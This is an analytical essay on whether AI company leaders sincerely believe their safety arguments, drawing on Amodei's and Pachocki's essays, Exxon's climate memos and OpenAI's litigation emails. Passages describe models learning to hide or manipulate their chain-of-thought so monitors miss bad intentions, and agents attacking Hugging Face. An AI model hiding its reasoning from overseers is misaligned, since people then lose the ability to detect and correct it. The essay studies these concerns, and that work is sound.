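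Amodei wrote that slowing down had "made little sense" in 2023, when models were too weak for extra study to be worthwhile. He now thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He changed his mind because of AI's growing part in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

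That gives outsiders a date, which most of the companies' earlier conditions did not. If well-informed evaluators find in September 2027 that AI agents are still far from having this ability, Amodei should become less worried. But he described what agents might be able to do, so the lack of an attack would not by itself show he was wrong.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
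2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law or other rules stand in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not slow anything. The pretraining delay, announced 11 weeks later, went further.

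The change of position also came at an awkward time, less than seven months after Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. Amodei could reply that the old commitment might have made Anthropic stop alone, whereas he wanted everyone to slow down together. In his November essay, he still rejected a pause, partly because an authoritarian state might then build AI first. His position is consistent, but it leaves Anthropic to decide how much to slow down while it waits for the others.

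In *An Alien Mind*, published six days before Amodei's September essay, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. In July he had signed the petition for tools that would make a slowdown possible. He now hoped that companies would voluntarily slow down often until they had common safety standards.

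The main reason Pachocki gave for greater caution was that OpenAI's safety research could rely less and less on reading models' reasoning to detect bad intentions. Reasoning models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. For this method to work, training must not reward or punish the reasoning itself, or the model could learn to hide what it is thinking. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it down.

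This was an unwelcome finding about a method that Pachocki called OpenAI's primary bet, and he used it to argue for more caution, as someone who held a safety argument on its merits would. But he may not have freely chosen when to publish it. Mowshowitz (2026), whose commentary is also titled *An Alien Mind*, thought Pachocki had hurried to correct misunderstandings after a leak about changes to OpenAI's models made the situation look even worse than it was.

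Pachocki kept much of OpenAI's older position. He wrote that the company was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He added that greatly accelerating this research was not necessarily the right choice for the field. Constantin (2026) noted in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that on the day Pachocki's essay appeared, OpenAI reported that its agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Fortune (2026) quotes a post in which OpenAI acknowledged that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full self-improvement.

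A company can sincerely want an agreement to slow down while still racing its competitors, just as a driver can want a speed limit while keeping up with traffic. But the company can go on racing as long as it thinks the others will, so it matters how hard it tries to get an agreement. OpenAI representatives told reporters that they had discussed a pause with Anthropic and Google, according to ABC News. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supported pacing through joint action and government incentives, but its detailed proposals concerned cybersecurity, and it said that proposals for pacing would come soon.

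A company risks little by calling for a joint slowdown if nobody is likely to act on the call, just as it risks little by backing a bill that will probably fail. Condon quotes President Trump telling reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The companies' own delays are therefore better evidence of sincerity than their appeals to others.

### Were the warnings publicity?

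Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that talk of extinction advertises the product, because a technology powerful enough to end civilisation can surely handle routine work such as answering emails. He does not claim that the danger is invented, but he thinks the warnings can be "*both* alarmist and advertising", whether or not anyone intends them as advertising.

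Others focused on who stood to gain. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Amodei was calling for restraint while Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to list its shares and promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. He concluded that the industry should not regulate itself, a conclusion that does not depend on Amodei being insincere. ABC News reported that the companies had used Jacob Coxon's resignation to present themselves as cautious market leaders when they needed new capital.

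Alexander answered in October with three points, which he thought showed that all such accounts of a corporate plot were clearly false.

He first argued that experts with no stake in the big AI companies are just as worried. In the 2024 survey he cites, 72% of AI researchers also wanted safety research prioritized more. Two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began warning the public in 2023. The third, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he is not worried.

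This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear. Hinton is a less clear example of an unaffiliated expert than Alexander suggests, since he worked for Google until 2023, though he left to speak about the danger. Worried researchers may also be more likely to answer a survey about risk, but only an enormous bias could explain away the results. However, this evidence does not refute Serazio, because a company can profit from repeating a fear that independent experts share.

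Alexander's second point was that the leaders had the same fears before they had companies to promote. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei took part in a debate about the danger from superintelligence, and a 62-page record of it survives. On a podcast in 2017, while working at OpenAI, he worried about an arms race and hoped that organisations building AI could learn to cooperate. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI developers that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley told The New Yorker that Greg Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

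These records make it unlikely that Amodei adopted his fears to sell shares in 2026. They also show that his September proposal for coordination revived an idea he had supported nine years earlier. But Alexander overstates the case when he says the leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" all along. Amodei says that in 2023 he saw little sense in slowing down, so his call to slow down is much newer than his fear. A belief he has held since 2013 also cannot explain why he published a particular essay ten weeks before the share sale.

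Other evidence about timing mostly favours Amodei. He had published a warning in January, long before the share sale. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought its remedies more valuable than its warnings. The two events Amodei cited in September had happened that summer. He disclosed the six-week delay on 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. If he had wanted the delay to attract investors to the sale, he would have announced it earlier. He might have kept quiet to avoid alarming them, but that would be the opposite of the publicity that critics describe.

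The third point was that such a plot would be incredibly dumb. Warnings of extinction can frighten customers and encourage governments to restrict the product. Suppose, with invented figures, that the warnings raised a $1 trillion company's value by 2%, or $20 billion, but also raised the chance of a law that would halve its value by 5 percentage points. The expected loss would be $25 billion, which is more than the gain. If the chance rose by only 2 points, the expected loss would be $10 billion and the plot would be profitable.

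Alexander's conclusion therefore depends on how likely strict laws were, and Trump was publicly calling the danger a hoax. Executives can also misjudge what will benefit them. This point is the weakest of the three, and it is evidence only against a deliberate plot. It does not apply if Amodei said what he believed and the marketing staff were happy with the result.

Together, his points make it very unlikely that the companies invented their fear, but they may still have chosen convenient moments to express a real one. Most of the delays don't fit that milder accusation well, because a company looking for attention could have published more essays at much lower cost.

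### Fear of AI and belief in releasing it

Alexander was answering people who doubted that AI companies' leaders really fear AI. The leaders' case for building it also depends on their belief that their own work makes the outcome safer. Someone can be terrified of AI and still build it for money or prestige, or because they cannot bear to watch somebody else do it. Amodei's remarks in 2013 are good evidence of his fear, but he made them before Anthropic existed, and they are not evidence about whether Anthropic reduces the danger.

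Sincere fear may even increase the temptation to reason badly about release. An executive who thinks AI might kill everyone needs a very good reason to keep selling it, and so has a stronger motive for the biased search that Kunda described than one who thinks it is harmless. The more frightened Amodei and Pachocki are, the more they need it to be true that a careful company should be at the frontier.

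Evidence about the second belief must come from choices where releasing a model conflicts with making the world safer. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in April is useful evidence. Pachocki wrote that the strongest argument he could see for quickly training much smarter models was the need to build defences against other AI. A company that believed this would give defenders access before attackers could get it, as Anthropic did.

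How Anthropic decided to end the restriction in June would reveal more about its motives. If it waited until its partners had repaired a certain share of the flaws they found, or until its safeguards passed a test set in advance, it was acting on its argument for the restriction. If it had planned a longer restriction and shortened it when a rival was about to release something similar, competition mattered more. Internal messages from May would probably show which happened.

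A company's willingness to give up first place would also help show whether its safety reasoning is sincere. Amodei says the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to do the same, and that it could set an example from second place. Mowshowitz does not think Anthropic's example is good enough to justify running both races. Anyone who accepts Amodei's argument on its merits should want to know how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling behind, and how much the field would slow down. A six-week delay suggests that Anthropic will risk part of its lead, but not that it would accept losing it.

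### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic has also held a position under pressure from the US government. It sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

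A majority of the judges accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled differently on a parallel designation under another law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

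Anthropic did well on the cost-change test because it kept its position after the government began to punish it, even though giving way would have been the easiest way to end the dispute. The refusal may have pleased employees and some customers, but a company looking for easy approval is unlikely to have chosen a fight with the Pentagon. This makes it less likely that Anthropic's leaders adopt principles only when they are profitable.

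It bears only indirectly on their reasons for releasing models, because Anthropic was willing to supply Claude to the military and objected to two uses. Anthropic could enforce those limits and still sell to everyone else, whereas holding back a dangerous model means refusing nearly every customer while rivals take the business. The decision to hold back a model also depends on uncertain test results, which leave much more room for wishful thinking than a request to remove a ban on mass surveillance does.

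## What private documents showed at Exxon and OpenAI

Private records are the most direct evidence of why a company acted, because their writers were not trying to persuade the public. Strategic justification becomes less likely if executives tell one another what they tell everybody else, and very likely if they privately dismiss an argument they make in public. Outsiders seldom see such records from AI companies, though a lawsuit has exposed many of OpenAI's. The oil company Exxon is a useful comparison because outsiders can now check its scientists' private forecasts against decades of temperature measurements.

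### Exxon's climate projections

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, January 2023) compared the company's forecasts with the warming that followed. It reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists, and found 16 temperature projections in 12 of them. Seven of the 12 were internal memos from 1977 to 1985, and five were published papers from 1985 to 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections and took the other four from outside researchers.

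The researchers scored each projection in two ways. The first compared predicted and actual warming per decade. The second compared predicted and actual warming relative to the extra heat that greenhouse gases trapped, so that a wrong guess about future emissions would not count against a good climate model. A projection passed if its difference from the measurements was within the margin of error. Ten of the 16 projections passed on the first measure and 12 on the second. Some projections were high or low variants of one forecast, and when the researchers counted each forecast once, 10 of 12 passed on the first measure and 9 of 12 on the second. The pass rate therefore ranged from 63% to 83%.

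They also calculated a skill score:

skill = 1 − (typical error of the projection ÷ typical error of predicting no warming)

If the world warmed by 0.20°C a decade and a projection said 0.17°C, the score would be 1 − 0.03/0.20, or 85%. The 16 projections averaged 67%. The company's own models averaged 72% on one measure and 75% on the other, while 18 academic and government projections averaged 69%.

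| Subject | What company scientists reported | What the company said in public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability of the models | Uncertainty of about ±21%, which excluded the possibility of no human-caused warming | Projections rest on "completely unproven climate models" or speculation (chief executive, 1999) |
| When people could detect human-caused warming | About 2000, give or take five years (reports from 1979 to 1985) | Uncertainty still limits judgments about the human role (2004) |
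| Effect of 600 rather than 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide | 1.3°C more warming (implied by a 1982 projection) | The models are not good enough to know (chief executive, 2015) |

What Exxon's scientists told their managers, and how confidently, matters more for judging the company's sincerity than how accurate their forecasts turned out to be, since nobody could know that in 1982. The 1982 projection appeared in a confidential briefing that circulated widely among Exxon's management. A 1988 internal memo then set out a public-affairs strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions".

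ExxonMobil has replied that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. Its best defence is that its scientists published some of this work in journals, which a company trying to hide the work would be unlikely to allow. But far more people hear a chief executive than read a climate journal. The executives spoke decades after the early memos and may have talked themselves into doubting the science, so the documents are stronger evidence against the company than against any individual. Two of the study's three authors have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns against them. That is a reason to check their scoring, which other researchers can do because the documents are public.

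### What OpenAI's founders wrote to one another

Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who gave it $38 million in its early years, sued the company in 2024 for abandoning its nonprofit mission. OpenAI published some of his emails in its defence, and the lawsuit made many more public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them.

In May 2015, seven months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". This is an early form of the argument that it matters who builds AI, and Altman made it in private before he had an AI company to defend. But he was also asking a rich man for help, and Musk feared Google's AI lab, DeepMind, so much that he later wrote it was causing him "extreme mental stress". Mother Jones' *The Oligarchy Is Afraid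 of Itself Too* (2026) reports that Musk suggested calling the new lab "Freemind" to signal its opposition to DeepMind. The founders' fear of concentrated power appears in both their private messages and their launch announcement.

The emails also contain reasons that the announcement left out. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the text was to attract talented people. He had earlier proposed announcing $1 billion in funding, because the $100 million the others had planned would sound hopeless compared with Google's spending. Musk said the larger figure was real and promised to cover any shortfall. In a March post about the lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) said the nonprofit had raised a total of less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

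The most revealing message is Ilya Sutskever's email about openness. On 2 January 2016, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, warned Musk that giving AI away might increase the danger. (Hassabis's signature appears in the version published by Internal Tech Emails.) Sutskever replied for OpenAI's founders that if AI advanced suddenly, sharing everything could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe system, so OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit, and that it was fine not to share the science. In parentheses, he added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

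Two months later, Greg Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at Wired magazine who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He wrote that sharing was the best way to benefit the world in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. OpenAI was therefore ready to tell a journalist that its openness might end, and why, but the draft did not mention recruitment.

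That omission does not make the safety reason false. Sutskever gave it to colleagues when OpenAI had no product to protect, which is fair evidence that he believed it. His message also somewhat supports OpenAI's later account of GPT-2, since it shows that in 2016 at least one founder was worried about a sudden jump in AI capabilities. But the policy was convenient at both stages, because openness attracted researchers while the lab was small and secrecy would protect its lead once it had one.

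In its March 2024 post, OpenAI ended its quotation from Sutskever with an ellipsis just before the words about recruitment. The emails it published alongside the post included the full clause, as VentureBeat shows, but anyone who read only the main text would have missed the commercial part of the reasoning.

### Brockman's notes and the move to a for-profit company

OpenAI created a for-profit arm in March 2019, saying it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff. The private record supports this: a second post by OpenAI (2024), from December, reproduces a July 2017 email in which Sutskever wanted to go from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible and expected to need exponentially more money each year.

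The same post includes a less flattering email from that September. Sutskever and Brockman had nearly accepted terms that would have given Musk control of a for-profit OpenAI. They told Musk and Altman that they had let the prospect of "financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and so had not pushed back over who would control AGI. This is close to a confession of motivated reasoning, which they noticed only when they were about to sign, and they risked the deal by admitting it. They also told Altman that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

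Fortune (2026) quotes a private note from September 2017 in which Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026), he acknowledges that wealth was a secondary motivation that "definitely mattered" to him. Brockman could want to be a billionaire and still believe that OpenAI needed capital. His desire for wealth gave him a reason not to look hard for a nonprofit alternative, but OpenAI did need chips.

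Musk and OpenAI fought hardest over Brockman's notes from 6 November 2017. Musk's lawyers quoted him as writing that he could not say "we are committed to the non-profit", because if OpenAI became a for-profit company (a "b-corp" in the notes) three months later, "then it was a lie". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints more of the entry, in which Brockman wrote that they should instead say they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. OpenAI says that he and Sutskever were deciding whether to accept Musk's demand for a commitment, and turned it down because accepting would have been deceptive. According to Fortune, Brockman and Altman had just assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit.

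The fuller text helps OpenAI, since someone planning to lie would have little need to find an honest way to put things. But the entry also says that Musk could "correctly" complain that they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit company without him. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, wrote in January 2026 that the notes "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), that was enough to send the case to trial, though other readings may be innocent. Brockman later testified that he had never promised Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*).

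### The trial and its outcome

The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026. Some of the testimony concerned safety more directly than the notes did. AI Directory reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman had falsely told her the company's lawyers had excused a new model from review by its deployment safety board. If she is right, Altman got around a safeguard that OpenAI presented as part of careful release. Her testimony is a memory rather than a record from the time, but a message from the lawyers could confirm or refute it. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* quotes her complaint that he would tell one person one thing and another the opposite.

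According to Axios, Altman testified that Musk had himself wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it. Musk also owned a competitor, xAI, which would have gained from a ruling against OpenAI.

On 18 May the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). PBS reported that Musk promised to appeal. The verdict does not show whether OpenAI's leaders were sincere.

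### The New Yorker on the "countries plan"

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a 16,000-word investigation of Altman in The New Yorker, and they discuss it in the podcast *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*. The investigation drew on memos compiled by Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who had both left OpenAI to start rival companies. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), the reporters described the memos as an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations.

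The part of the investigation most relevant to safety arguments describes what followed Page Hedley's 2017 proposal for a coalition to avert an arms race. Brockman reportedly suggested nearly the opposite, that OpenAI raise money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps in a bidding war. Staff called it the "countries plan". Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* quotes Hedley's summary of the premise, which he said nobody disputed: AI might be the most destructive technology ever invented, so "what if we sold it to Putin?" Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described a prisoner's dilemma in which it would become dangerous for any country not to fund the company.

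PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* reports that OpenAI called the description of the plan ridiculous and said people had at most casually discussed ideas for encouraging cooperation between nations. The article also cites The New Yorker, which reviewed documents from the time and reported that executives liked the plan and dropped it only after employees discussed quitting.

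If the magazine's account is right, this comes closer to the Exxon pattern than anything in the emails. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI was unwilling to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". A bidding war between nuclear powers would probably have started such a race. But companies discuss many bad ideas they never carry out, and Clark now works for a rival, Anthropic. Separate reporting by Keach Hagey, Altman's biographer, supports part of the story. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* summarises her account, in which Amodei found the idea of selling AGI to governments unacceptable and Brockman did not. The documents would show whether Brockman was making a proposal or thinking aloud.

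### How private records can mislead

Lawyers quote the lines that help their side. For example, Musk's filing said he had wanted OpenAI to remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor", but in the full call notes he was discussing how to move from a nonprofit to a company that would be essentially philanthropic.

A large enough archive will contain something that makes almost anyone look bad. Suppose an honest executive writes one line per 1,000 pages that looks bad out of context, and a dishonest one writes five. In 5,000 pages, the honest executive would write about five such lines and the dishonest one about 25. Both have a more than 99% chance of writing at least one, so a single damaging quotation hardly helps to tell them apart. The number of such lines would distinguish them, but only a reader who can see the whole archive can count them.

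Diaries are also hard to interpret because people use them to try out thoughts they later reject. In the entry where he worried about lying, Brockman also wrote that taking the nonprofit from Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". He may have felt guilty about planning to do it, or he may have been giving his reason not to.

People also keep things out of writing. In December 2018 Altman offered to discuss fundraising and hardware with Musk but wrote that he "would prefer not to put either of those in email". He may only have been protecting business secrets. Since the trial, AI executives know that a lawyer may read their notes to a jury, so future records will probably be more careful and less informative.

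Private messages are also written for an audience. In a January 2018 email to a donor who cared about both safety and winning, Brockman called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool and said that keeping it required more work on safety, "rather than the fig leaf" seen at other institutions. He was treating safety as a way to gain an advantage, but he also wrote that it does not matter who wins if everyone dies. The email is consistent with Brockman sincerely caring about safety and also seeing the benefits of being trusted.

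### Why OpenAI's records are harder to read than Exxon's

Exxon's scientists and executives disagreed about a matter of fact, which temperature measurements eventually settled. In private, OpenAI's founders mostly wrote the same things they said in public, but added motives such as recruitment and money. Leaving out a motive in public is weaker evidence of bad faith than contradicting a public statement in private, because people often have several reasons for a decision and announce the most respectable one.

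People at an AI company may privately believe what is convenient for the company. Brockman wrote in a January 2018 email that OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. More than five years later, it still had no solution for superintelligent systems. Brockman may have been trying to impress Musk, but if he meant it, his private optimism was as convenient as anything OpenAI told the public. Looking for contradictions between his private and public statements would then reveal no bias. Only comparing his prediction with later events, or with what OpenAI's safety researchers were telling him at the time, could show that his judgment was biased.

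Anthropic's private talk raises the same problem. According to The Decoder, its staff compare OpenAI to the tobacco industry, and Amodei called Altman "mendacious" internally. This suggests that they believe their public claim that a more careful company is needed at the frontier. But they would also want to believe it, because their work is easier to justify if their main rival is reckless.

Most of OpenAI's exposed records date from 2015 to 2018, before the company argued for iterative deployment or made the overhang argument, so they provide little evidence of whether Altman believed either one. Musk also sued OpenAI but not Anthropic, so outsiders have seen far more of OpenAI's private records. The shortage of embarrassing diaries from Anthropic is therefore not evidence that nobody there wrote any.

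### Records that outsiders can already obtain

Anyone can read the exhibits that the court unsealed in Musk's case. Federal lobbying reports list the bills a company worked on, and campaign-finance records list large donors. Company registers can also be useful. OpenAI published the registration of "Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.", which Musk's wealth manager had created in September 2017, to show that Musk had once supported a for-profit OpenAI.

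Now that Anthropic has gone public, its securities filings are a good place to check whether it tells investors the same things it tells everyone else. Investors who bought shares in the offering can sue if the registration statement contained an important falsehood or left out a fact needed to keep it from misleading them, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive. An essay on a chief executive's website carries much less legal risk. Anthropic's October filing, as Mowshowitz read it, agrees with the company's 2026 policy and Amodei's essays on not slowing down unilaterally. This counts modestly in the company's favour, especially after the leaked 2023 investor pitch.

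Lawyers list every danger they can think of in a company's filings, because the company is more likely to be sued over a risk it omitted than over one it exaggerated. A general warning that AI could cause a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence of what executives believe. A specific statement, such as Anthropic's November declaration that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, is stronger evidence because it could later be shown to be false.

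Legal liability also does not guarantee that anyone can prove deception. In 2019 a New York judge rejected the state's claim that ExxonMobil had misled investors about how it accounted for the future costs of climate rules. Internal debates over releasing a particular AI model are even harder to uncover, and will usually stay private unless an employee leaks them, a court orders disclosure or a legislature issues a subpoena.
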